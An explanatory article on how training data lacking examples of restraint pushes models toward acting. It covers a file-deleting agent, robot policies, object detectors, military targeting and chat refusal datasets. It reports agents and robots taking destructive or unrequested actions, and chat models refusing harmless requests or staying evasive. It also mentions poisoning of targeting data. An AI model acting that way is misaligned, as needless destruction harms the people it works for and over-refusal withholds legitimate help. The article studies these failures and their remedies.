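# How training data with few reasons to refrain makes harmful actions look routine to AI models

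## What a model learns when one side of a decision is missing

An AI model learns when to act from examples, and most of them record something somebody did, such as marking an object in a photograph, answering a question or deleting a file. The examples seldom include cases where somebody rightly did nothing, and they include the reason even less often. Negative-class neglect is a descriptive name for this gap, not an established term, and researchers in several fields have worked on parts of the problem under other names. A model trained on such one-sided records may come to treat a harmful action as the ordinary next step.

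### A folder to delete or leave

Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy its file storage. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through software tools, and this one can list, move and delete files. An employee asks it to free some space, and it finds a large shared folder that nobody has opened for a year. Deleting the folder would free the space, but the folder may hold the only copy of another team's contracts. Deleting, like paying or sending, is a destructive call, meaning a tool call that nobody can undo.

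In the positive class of cases, the right decision is to act, which here means deleting the folder. In the negative class, the right decision is to refrain, which may mean leaving the folder alone, asking its owner or reporting back to the employee. The base rate is the share of cases in which acting is right, and it can differ between the training data and actual use. A near miss, which researchers who build detectors call a hard negative, is a negative case that closely resembles a positive one, such as a folder of stale drafts that also contains one signed contract.

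The agent's habits come from several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model to imitate example responses. For an agent, the example is often a trajectory, the full record of its steps on one task. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries different actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of RL in which the reward comes from people's choices between responses. With any of these methods, developers can include restraint examples, where the correct outcome is to decline, ask, stop or report instead of acting. The effect of including few or none is easiest to work out for supervised fine-tuning.

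### How the ratio of cases outweighs a warning sign

An ideal learner that imitates past decisions combines two quantities:

log-odds of acting = log (likelihood ratio of the evidence) + log (act cases ÷ refrain cases)

The odds of acting are the probability of acting divided by the probability of refraining. The likelihood ratio is how common a piece of evidence is where acting is right, divided by how common it is where refraining is right. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of acting equal the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log of the case ratio, which is the number of cases where acting is right divided by the number where refraining is right. Alsulaimawi (2026) points out in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* that when the mix of cases changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same but the resulting probability changes. Networks trained with cross-entropy,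 the usual loss function for classifiers and language models, estimate that probability, so their estimates reflect the case ratio of their training data. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes an exception for training that weights the classes to correct for this ratio.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 folders, of which people rightly deleted 990 and rightly kept 10. The warning sign is a link to the folder from another team's documents. If 10% of the deleted folders and half of the kept folders have such a link, the sign is five times as common where deletion is wrong. The set would still contain 99 deleted folders with a link and only 5 kept ones. A model that matches these frequencies would delete a linked folder with probability 99/104, or about 95%.

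At a company where the true ratio is 4 to 1, the sign would appear on 80 out of 1,000 folders that should be deleted and 100 that should stay. The right probability of deleting a folder with the sign is therefore 80/180, or 44%. The sign is as informative as before, and only the second term of the formula has changed. The surplus of act cases in the training set offsets about two warning signs, so the agent would need to see three independent signs of this strength before its probability of deleting fell to 44%.

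The gap matters more when one mistake is worse than the other. If a wrongful deletion does ten times as much harm as a needless question, deletion is worth it only when the odds that it is right exceed 10 to 1. The agent trained on the skewed set puts those odds near 20 to 1 and deletes, while an agent with the right ratio puts them slightly below even and asks. In Alsulaimawi's medical example, a diagnostic system learns from patients at a specialist hospital, where referrals have raised the share of sick people, and then finds disease too often when it is used in primary care.

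In the skewed set, a learner has only five folders from which to learn about the sign in the negative class. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, can put the probability of a rare class well below its true value even with thousands of observations. Their rare events were wars and coups, and the method is far simpler than a language model, but when refraining is the rare outcome, the same error makes acting look more probable than it is. They also showed that an extra case from the rare class usually adds more information than an extra case from the common one.

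If the training data has no refrain cases, the model can learn that a tenth of deletable folders have the link, but not how many of the folders that should be kept have it. Without that second figure, the model can't use the link to decide whether to delete a folder. Every folder in the data was deleted, with or without the link, so the rule that fits best is to delete.

A language model only approximates this idealised learner. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating on evidence in a prompt. Even so, *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) describes majority-label bias, a model's tendency to favour whichever answer most of the earlier examples in its prompt had. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, even on a different task. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), a model fine-tuned to judge toxic comments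 answered "neutral" on product reviews more often than one fine-tuned on film reviews, which are only ever positive or negative. Balancing the training data may not remove every such bias, since a model fine-tuned on rebalanced product reviews in the same experiments leaned towards "negative" on film reviews. The formula is therefore a guide to the direction of the error, and the 95% is not a forecast for any actual agent.

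Ordinary test scores can hide the problem. On a test set with the same 99 to 1 ratio, an agent that deletes everything is right 99% of the time. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* addresses this with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, so an agent that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

A checkable definition of a "routine" action is one that the model gives a high probability without considering the alternative, so that it doesn't ask, check or stop at any point before the call. High probability alone is not a fault, since an agent should delete temporary files nearly every time. An agent that considers the alternative and still takes a harmful action has made a bad judgement, which is a different failure. Some training data gives the model no examples of an agent hesitating or weighing the alternative. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*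 (2026) uses trajectories made of instructions, tool calls and tool results, with no written reasoning, and each one ends when the agent completes its objective. It uses this format to isolate the effect of learning from actions.

### Five forms of neglect

A dataset can neglect the negative class without leaving it empty. In the folder example, the possibilities are these:

1. Refrain cases are absent. Every folder in the data ends up deleted.
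2. Refrain cases are present but only easy. The agent leaves a folder named "legal hold, do not delete", and the data has no near misses.
3. Refrain cases are present in one setting and not in another. The model has seen many chats in which an assistant declines to explain how to wipe a colleague's files, and no trajectory in which an agent holding a delete tool stops.
4. Refrain cases are present but unrewarded. During reinforcement learning the agent sometimes stops to ask, and earns no more than it would for failing, because the reward counts only finished tasks.
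5. Refrain cases are present without their reasons. The data shows that the agent left the folder, and omits that another team's contracts were in it. A learner can then attach the restraint to the folder's name or size, or to anything else that happened to be true of it.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Adding easy cases corrects the ratio of act to refrain cases, the second term of the formula. It doesn't correct the first term when the evidence is subtle, because a model can learn the likelihood ratio of a subtle sign only from cases that contain that sign.

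An experiment with simulated robots shows what models learn when their training data has no examples of refraining, and when it has only easy ones. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers train such models on demonstrations that begin with an instruction and end when the task is complete, and some delete the steps in which the robot stands still, so the data contains no examples of holding still. The researchers gave six trained models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, starting each model from 200 positions. All six moved the arm every time, and five went on to complete an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of their trials.

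Opening each instruction with a written order to stay still unless a task followed stopped none of the six, and in three of them it raised the number of unrequested tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned one model with restraint examples. In 15% of the training samples they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the correct movement to none. Across three training runs and 1,800 trials on inputs of this kind, the robot never completed a task, whereas a model fine-tuned identically but without the replacements did so in 60.5% to 63.0% of trials. (In two of the runs the arm still tended to drift, without touching anything.)

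Jang and colleagues then gave the robot instructions that looked like tasks but named objects missing from the kitchen. The restraint examples made almost no difference. The arm started every time, and the robot completed some task in 66% to 70% of trials, compared with 63.5% without the restraint examples. They conclude that the model had learned the surface features of non-tasks but not how to tell whether a task can be done. The result comes from one kitchen layout and one family of models, so the percentages may not carry over to others. The pattern is what the formula would suggest, since training on easy refrain cases taught the model to recognise only cases like those.

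### Why the records lack refrain cases

Training data contains few decisions to refrain partly because software logs record events, and leaving a folder alone is not an event. Researchers in process discovery, who reconstruct a company's procedures from its computer logs, met this problem long before there were AI agents. *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (Goedertier, Martens and colleagues, 2009) observes that event logs rarely contain information about steps that something prevented from taking place. One of its examples is an application for a driver's licence. A model that allows every step in any order is consistent with every sequence in the log, even though it would allow the licence to arrive before the exam.

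They manufactured the missing cases by assuming that whatever never happened at a given point could not happen there. This is a strong assumption, and they note that it becomes doubtful when a process has many possible orderings. Real negative cases are better where they exist. In *Discovering Process Models that Support Desired Behavior and Avoid Undesired Behavior*, Norouzifar and van der Aalst (2023) got better results from logs of both desirable and undesirable cases than other methods got from the desirable log alone. Such labels are scarce for agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that agent safety data usually lacks the correct action for each step, and that this is one reason supervised fine-tuning is hard to apply.

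Logging the non-actions would not be enough, because a non-action usually has no visible outcome. If the agent deletes the folder, a colleague's complaint can reveal the mistake, but if it leaves the folder, nobody finds out whether deletion would have been harmless. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) illustrate with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and judges do not release a random sample of defendants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of lending and hiring, where a bank sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes, and an employer sees the work only of the people it hires. Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability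 under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as the distortion that arises when only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a firm diagnosis.

When labels are selective, the only negative cases left are actions that went visibly wrong, and a dataset that keeps only successful trajectories discards those too. The problem also affects testing. D'Amour (2025) stresses in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new decision system comes from the system the new one is meant to improve on.

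Learning from successes alone is closely related to positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive examples have labels and everything else has none. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the diseases the patient doesn't have. A missing entry can mean that the patient does not have the disease or that nobody checked for it. Similarly, a kind of folder that never appears among the deletions may be one that nobody should delete, or one that nobody has needed to delete yet.

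The two can be separated if every permissible deletion has the same chance *c* of entering the record. The probability that a case is permissible then equals the probability that it is in the record, divided by *c*. With *c* at 25%, a kind of folder with a 20% chance of being in the record has an 80% chance of being permissible. But Bekker and Davis describe many settings where this assumption fails because positive cases that resemble negative ones are less likely to be labeled, as when a disease with few symptoms goes undiagnosed. If deletions follow that pattern, the record is sparsest near the boundary between permissible and impermissible deletions, where the agent most needs guidance.

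Robotics researchers have addressed the same ambiguity with inverse constraint learning, which tries to infer unstated prohibitions from demonstrations of safe behaviour and knowledge of what the demonstrator wanted. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) compares an expert with a learner that only maximises the reward for the task. Anything the learner does for extra reward that the expert does not do is probably forbidden. For example, an administrator who leaves the largest folder alone despite badly needing space gives evidence of a prohibition, but one with plenty of free space does not. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) combines inverse constraint learning with positive-unlabelled learning. It treats demonstrated states as permitted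 and the states on the reward-maximising learner's path as unlabelled, because only some of them can explain why the expert avoided that path.

These methods tend to be too cautious. Kim and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and say that it typically leads to constraints that forbid everything the expert did not do. If two possible prohibitions differ only in situations the expert never entered, the demonstrations cannot show which is correct. Demonstrations from varied tasks help because they take the expert into more situations. But Kim and colleagues' condition for identifying a constraint exactly calls for as many distinct experts as there are combinations of situation and action, each held back by the constraint. For a toy world with 100 situations and 5 actions, that is 500 experts. Even a successful method may recover something other than the rule itself. *Your Learned Constraint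 is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the result is the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, which is wider than the set of failures.

An imitator that has seen only deletions errs towards deleting, while a constraint learner that has seen only safe behaviour errs towards forbidding. Both have equally one-sided records, so the direction of the error depends on the learner's built-in assumptions. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem about detecting false statements. A detector that sees only true statements cannot succeed for most collections of possible worlds, however many statements it sees. If it also sees false statements labelled as false, success becomes possible for every countable collection. The same intuition applies to the folder, where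 no number of rightful deletions will contradict the rule "delete whatever is in the way", but a single labelled counterexample will. However, the theorem assumes unlimited time and examples, and it does not estimate how many labelled negatives a real agent would need.

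## Image detectors and military targeting systems

Researchers who build object detectors have dealt with a shortage of useful refrain cases since at least the 1990s. A detector draws a box around each object of a given kind and should leave the rest of the picture alone. Every photograph supplies plenty of refrain cases, because everything outside the marked objects is background. Most of this background, such as open sky or grass, is easy to rule out. Background that resembles the object is much rarer and causes many of the false alarms, as when a detector reports a jacket on the ground as a person. Military targeting systems can use the same kind of detector, where a false alarm can kill someone.

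### Hard negative mining and focal loss

Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background examples per object in detectors that slide a window across the image. A random sample of that background would be mostly sky and grass. Hard negative mining, the standard remedy, looks for the difficult part in four steps:

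1. Train the detector on all the marked objects and a small random sample of background.
2. Run it on a larger set of images and collect its false alarms.
3. Add these to the training set, labelled as background.
4. Train the detector again, and repeat the search if necessary.

Shrivastava and colleagues trace the method to face detectors of the mid-1990s, when it was called bootstrapping. In the formula for the log-odds of acting, it mainly corrects the likelihood ratio, because it adds near misses such as the jacket to the training data. Tool use also has near misses, where a request only looks as if it needs a tool call.

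The original loop suited small models, but it stops training during each search, which is too slow for a deep neural network that needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. Fast R-CNN, a popular detector, was therefore trained with random sampling again, using three background regions for every object region. Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside the training. For each image, their version scores about 2,000 candidate regions and learns only from the 64 or so with the largest errors. They point out that this removes the need for a fixed ratio, because the errors on a neglected class grow until the method starts to select it. This works only if the neglected class appears in the images.

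A year later, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every example and changed how much each one counts. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the usual loss and the focal loss are:

usual loss = −log(*p*)

focal loss = −(1 − *p*)^γ × log(*p*)

The extra factor shrinks the penalty on examples the model already gets right, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. If the model rates each of 1,000 easy background regions as 90% likely to be background, and one near miss as only 10% likely, the easy regions together outweigh the near miss by about 46 to 1 under the usual loss. The focal loss divides the penalty on each easy region by 100 and leaves the near miss with 81% of its penalty, so the near miss outweighs all 1,000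 easy regions by almost 2 to 1.

Both of these older techniques find or reweight near misses that are already in a collection of images, so they can't help with a look-alike that is missing from it.

### Recent measurements of false alarms

Even plain background pictures can help, up to a point. Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025), in *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, trained two detectors to find rubbish in a river near Strasbourg and added pictures of the empty river in shares from 0% to 40%. At 20%, both detectors found more of the objects, and precision, the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0.55 to 0.70 for the smaller detector and from 0.49 to 0.70 for the larger one. Beyond 20%, they missed more objects. The researchers attributed this to excessive caution, but caution should have reduced false alarms,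 and those increased too. The test set may explain part of the rise in false alarms, since it also gained empty pictures at every step, from none to 393. These results therefore don't establish 20% as a general rule.

Several recent projects deliberately included look-alikes in their training data. Datasets for drone detection commonly include birds, according to *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), because birds resemble drones in size, outline and flight path. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a tracker that finds people from the air. Its training data included 640 clips without people, showing things like swaying plants and shimmering water, and its developers think such clips have a disproportionate effect on the final false-alarm rate. *Breakout-picker* (2026) describes a network that detects damaged zones in the walls of boreholes. The researchers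 warn that a network trained only on examples of real damage overgeneralises. They found that adding look-alikes mainly reduced false alarms and made little difference to how the network outlined real damage.

In *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection*, a French project by de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2025) applied the mining loop to a small dataset of aerial photographs to find farm plants that turn waste into biogas. They kept the number of training images with such plants at 163 and added the detector's 100 most confident false alarms in each of two rounds. On a validation set that included difficult look-alikes, average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.26 to 0.29 and then to 0.59. Accuracy on the plants' tanks, which resemble oil tanks, rose from 0.14 to 0.86. The researchers had considered adding more images of real plants,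 but early experiments showed limited benefit. Their figures measure accuracy, not the number of false alarms. Because the training set grew in each round, the figures also don't separate the effect of the new images' difficulty from the effect of their number.

The loop needs a person to check what it collects. Across one region, the detector of de Senneville and colleagues reported 311 sites, 123 of which were missing from the official list. Inspection showed that 63 of those 123 were real plants. In another case of the positive-unlabelled problem, an automatic loop would have labelled these 63 as background and trained the detector to miss the plants it was meant to find.

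The labels a detector can choose from when it is used also affect how many false reports it makes. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that look for whatever a user names in a text query. They fine-tuned the detectors on forest pictures of people and lost belongings, then ran them on 4,400 pictures with nobody in them. When the query named only "person", one detector, GroundingDINO, made about 5,170 false reports of people. When the query also named clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags, it made about 300. False reports from two other detectors fell by factors of about nine and three. The fourth detector processes each name separately, and its reports did not change.

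With the short query, 79% of GroundingDINO's false alarms were on belongings. The detector may label a jacket "person" because the query includes no better label, although the researchers say that their results do not establish this. With the short query, GroundingDINO made more false alarms after fine-tuning than before, even though the fine-tuning data included labelled jackets and bags. Training on examples of look-alikes may therefore help little if the model has no other label available. However, naming more objects in the query can make a detector miss a real person.

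### Threat signatures and protected emblems

A targeting system has to find an object and determine whether attacking it is permitted. Research on detection often covers only the first task. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models in a military setting and merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single vehicle class. This allowed it to evaluate models trained on civilian images, but a model unable to tell a bus from a tank could still get a perfect score.

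A civilian bus is not a lawful target, so a targeting system should classify it as a non-target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into stages. A military decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method and the features that will identify them, classifies each candidate, and then locates the selected targets. An error at any stage can make a civilian a target, for example if civilians share the chosen features. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, not only the final human decision.

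*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a Just Security article written during the 2026 US campaign against Iran, argues in different terms that targeting systems neglect the negative class. According to the article, they learn mainly threat signatures, which are patterns associated with enemy forces or past attacks. Much of the available battlefield data comes from the US "war on terror" and the war in Ukraine, and consists of combat and lawful targets at the front. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal, which mark people and objects under special legal protection, "appear to be absent from training sets or treated as background noise".

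If the emblems are absent from the training data, the model has learned nothing about them. If they are labeled as background, it has learned that they make no difference, so it would score a marked ambulance like any other truck. A background label marks part of the picture as containing nothing to report. An example that teaches restraint would have to cover the whole truck, with "do not recommend a strike" as the correct outcome.

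Many ordinary habits of aid workers could count as evidence of a military unit. Just Security notes that they often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, distribute supplies from secure compounds to prevent theft, communicate a great deal, and stay in regular contact with armed groups to coordinate their movements. An emblem is one of the few signs that a convoy is not military, but many organisations use their own logos instead of the legally protected emblems. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen, although Just Security offers no evidence that an algorithm selected it.

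US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons, but according to Just Security, the department has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Just Security considers this a breach of the duty in Article 57. The United States has not ratified the protocol, so its duty rests on customary law, which Wolf thinks likely contains the same rule. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) quotes the directive's commitment to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", but that commitment is too general to test a system against.

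### The Kabul strike

In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. US forces had seen him load water jugs into his car and believed the containers held explosives. Just Security connects the strike to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. According to Just Security, the programme's software was a response to car bombs, and systems of this type could search surveillance video for activity that resembled earlier attacks. It compares the case with an Israeli strike in November 2023, which killed a woman and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after the family had loaded water jugs into a car.

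Nobody outside the militaries and their contractors knows whether an algorithm nominated either car, or what the training sets contain. Just Security concedes that it is impossible to know how the targets were selected and calls algorithmic nomination "a very real possibility". The inspector general who investigated the Kabul strike cited confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, but did not release the report or disclose the methods used. People watching the video without software could have made the same mistake. The strike therefore illustrates how neglecting the negative class could kill someone, but it is not evidence that this happened.

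If software did flag the cars, the training data could have contributed in two ways. It may have included few scenes of people loading harmless containers, which would make the likelihood ratio for "loads containers into a car" far too high. Or it may have come from a war with many car bombs, which would make the ratio of act to refrain cases too high for use anywhere else. Just Security emphasizes the age of the data, since car bombs have hardly featured in recent conflicts. That explanation fits Lebanon better than Kabul, which was in the same war that produced much of the data. For Kabul, a shortage of harmless look-alikes is more plausible. Footage of people loading cars must be plentiful, but the selective labels problem applies because a military has little reason to follow up on a car it never suspected.

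### Detecting what must not be attacked

Published work suggests that software can recognise an emblem fairly easily in good conditions. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) shows that Faster R-CNN, an off-the-shelf detector, can find red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. When the box around a cross lies inside the box around a tent, software can use a simple rule to infer that the tent is protected. In trials of surrender detection, software picked out a person with a white flag, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. These examples are individual video images, so they show that recognition is possible but not how often it fails.

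Devitt and colleagues suggest adding a separate system, "MinAI", rather than teaching a targeting model restraint. MinAI would recognise only what nobody may attack and would serve as a safety net for human decisions. A false detection could stop a lawful strike, but if MinAI misses a protective emblem, the people in charge are no worse off than without it, provided that they do not relax their own checks. Training the targeting model itself on examples of restraint does not guarantee this, because the training could also change how the model scores everything else.

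Part of the case for such a safety net is that people often make mistakes. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, most of which happened because forces missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. Forces in Afghanistan and Yemen attacked hospitals that had reported their locations and displayed a protective sign. Software might have caught some of these errors, but it would face the same physical limits as people. Dust or darkness can hide an emblem, and a pilot using an infrared sensor may not be able to tell a coloured cross from the surface around it.

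*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) explores an emblem that the common sensors of autonomous weapons could recognise. Just Security welcomes work on a new emblem but thinks that existing proposals face high technical hurdles and wants the present emblems tested first. Protected buildings are a different problem because many have no standard appearance. Blanchard and Bruun give the hypothetical example of software that learns to recognise civilian buildings from Western architecture, such as churches, and then has to identify protected buildings elsewhere. Its training data would include Western examples of buildings not to attack, but none from the places where it is used.

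### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Just Security wants the Pentagon to introduce pass/fail tests in which a targeting algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that the International Committee of the Red Cross set up a working group on shared training data and standards. Before a system is used, the regional commander would have to certify that it had been validated for local aid organisations and civilian conditions. Just Security also wants Congress to require the Pentagon to disclose which algorithms were involved in incidents of civilian harm, which would begin to answer the questions left open by the Kabul strike.

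The pass/fail test should also include lawful targets, ideally the same type of truck with and without an emblem, because otherwise a system that never recommends a strike would pass. It would also need many trials. If a system passes 300 independent trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. Such a system could still recommend strikes on as many as 100 out of 10,000 marked vehicles. The trials must also resemble the conditions where the system will be used. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

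One objection is that fighters could paint a red cross on their own trucks. Just Security replies that the law already forbids this, and that an enemy's crime does not remove the duty to protect civilians. This answers the legal question better than the statistical one, because an emblem is strong evidence of protected status only while fighters rarely use it. Widespread misuse would weaken that evidence for both people and software. But the proposed test restricts only what the algorithm recommends, so officers with other evidence that a marked truck carries weapons could still decide for themselves, within the law.

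Just Security also accepts that an enemy might poison the training data by tampering with examples so that the system learns something false. Devitt and colleagues would protect the data against tampering and forbid developers to start from models trained on unverified data. These precautions are somewhat at odds with sharing a dataset. If many militaries train on the same images, a single successful manipulation could affect all of them, and an enemy could study the images to find what the resulting systems overlook.

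Militaries can answer that an algorithm only makes suggestions. Wolf reports that Israel responded to press accounts of its software by pointing to the wider process, in which its forces verify targets as they would without AI. The value of that safeguard depends on what people check. According to a disputed account in +972 Magazine, operators of an Israeli system called Lavender confirmed only that a proposed target was male. That check could not catch any civilian man whom the software had misclassified. Human Rights Watch adds that people tend to defer to a machine's output even when it may be wrong. It calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states put safeguards in place, a much stronger demand than a test for emblems.

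The proposal's main limitation is that most civilians carry no emblem. Just Security mentions none on the cars in Kabul or Lebanon, and it describes emblem recognition as an achievable first step that will not end civilian harm. The kitchen robots of Jang and colleagues learned to refrain only in the easy cases. A marked ambulance is also a comparatively easy case, so a targeting system could similarly learn to spare only what is marked with a red cross.

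Training on emblems could make unmarked civilians less safe. Suppose 90% of the refrain cases in a training set carry an emblem and none of the targets do. Targets are then ten times as likely as refrain cases to lack an emblem, so the model would learn to treat a missing emblem as evidence for a strike. But in a city where 1% of civilian vehicles carry an emblem, a missing emblem is almost no evidence that a vehicle is a target, because 99% of civilian vehicles lack one too. To avoid this error, the training set would need many unmarked civilians among its refrain cases, including people loading water into a car.

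## Refusal examples in chat training

In chat, the positive class is requests a model should answer, and the negative class is requests it should refuse. Developers have deliberately added refusals to chat training data since at least 2022, so chat models show what happens when a dataset gains a negative class. Adding a small number of refusals quickly reduced harmful answers. Adding more also taught models to refuse harmless requests, often because the request contained a single alarming word.

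### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

The AI company Anthropic built one of the first large chat datasets with a negative class. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it paid crowdworkers to talk to a model that offered two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The conversation continued from the chosen response. A preference model learned from these choices and supplied the reward for RLHF.

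The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Both kinds were necessary because a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness, for example, tended to favour the more harmful response. Preference models trained on the mixture learned to judge both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

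The method had a side effect. Because workers always continued from the worse response, the harmlessness conversations went downhill, and they contained few examples of an assistant handling a dangerous conversation well. A comparison between two bad responses shows which one is worse, but it doesn't show what a good one looks like. The easiest way to be less harmful than the alternative is to say almost nothing. Bai and colleagues conceded that their choice was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior", and advised others to have workers pick the better response instead. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, reports that the assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation, because the workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. (The data was also all chat, which mattered later, when Claude models began to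 use tools.)

Refusing harmful requests is also a different skill from abstention, where a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. In a separate test, the three most confident mistakes by Anthropic's largest preference model all involved an honest admission of ignorance. In one, the preference models strongly favoured a polished explanation of US presidential elections with wrong numbers over a reply that admitted not knowing. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models did badly because people had written these replies, while the training data contained only text from models.

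### A few hundred refusals, and then too many

Many open models of 2023 had few or no refusals in their fine-tuning data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to a set of 20,000 general instructions with responses. The safety examples were mostly refusals that GPT-3.5 wrote in reply to requests from Anthropic's data. Without these examples, a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it greatly. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

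With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues designed to measure over-refusal. The full set has 250 harmless prompts that share words or topics with harmful ones, such as questions about where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. The harmless prompts are near misses in reverse, because the right decision is to answer.

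The likelihood ratio can explain the over-refusal, but the overall ratio of cases cannot, because safety examples made up only 9% of that training set. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 100 of the 2,000 requests that the model learns to refuse and in 2 of the 20,000 that it learns to answer. A model that matches these frequencies would refuse 98% of requests containing the word, including the one about weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect a cause of this kind. They think their data had too few examples like those in XSTest.

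Whether a model refused also depended on the form of the request. A model trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than a model trained to refuse instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. Even the model trained without safety data responded safely when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it often complied when instructed to write an argument for the same claim. A model can therefore say that an action is wrong and still carry it out, which is a reason not to judge an agent by what it says in chat.

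Meta studied the same trade-off with far more data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data in steps to about 100,000. Refusals of ordinary requests remained rare, at about 0.05%, but the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests with alarming wording rose from 15% to 27%. For Llama 3, Meta included borderline requests with helpful answers in the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety. It also reports that the larger model was better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones.

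### The share of ordinary requests

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied only the amount of ordinary data used to train a small Brazilian model. They had first tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In one attempt, although an earlier version of their model learned to rank refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly in the training pairs, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests when writing its own responses. Training the model to imitate refusals worked much better, but a version trained on 1,539 refusals and only 200 general examples also refused 17 of 34 harmless requests.

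They then trained the model six times on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, raising the share of general data from 10% to 60% across the runs, which implies that refusals fell from about three quarters of the mix to a third. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at 10% general data to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request up to 30% general data, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them above that.

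The fall fits the formula for the log-odds of acting, since more cases where answering is right make answering more likely. The rise at 60% does not fit, but it may be noise. Each over-refusal figure comes from a single training run tested on 34 requests, and the rate doubled because the model wrongly refused four of them instead of two. The version that Menezes and colleagues released had almost the same mix as the 50% run, with 48.3% general data, but it wrongly refused four requests, as the 60% run did, so two runs with nearly identical data can differ by as much as the supposed rise.

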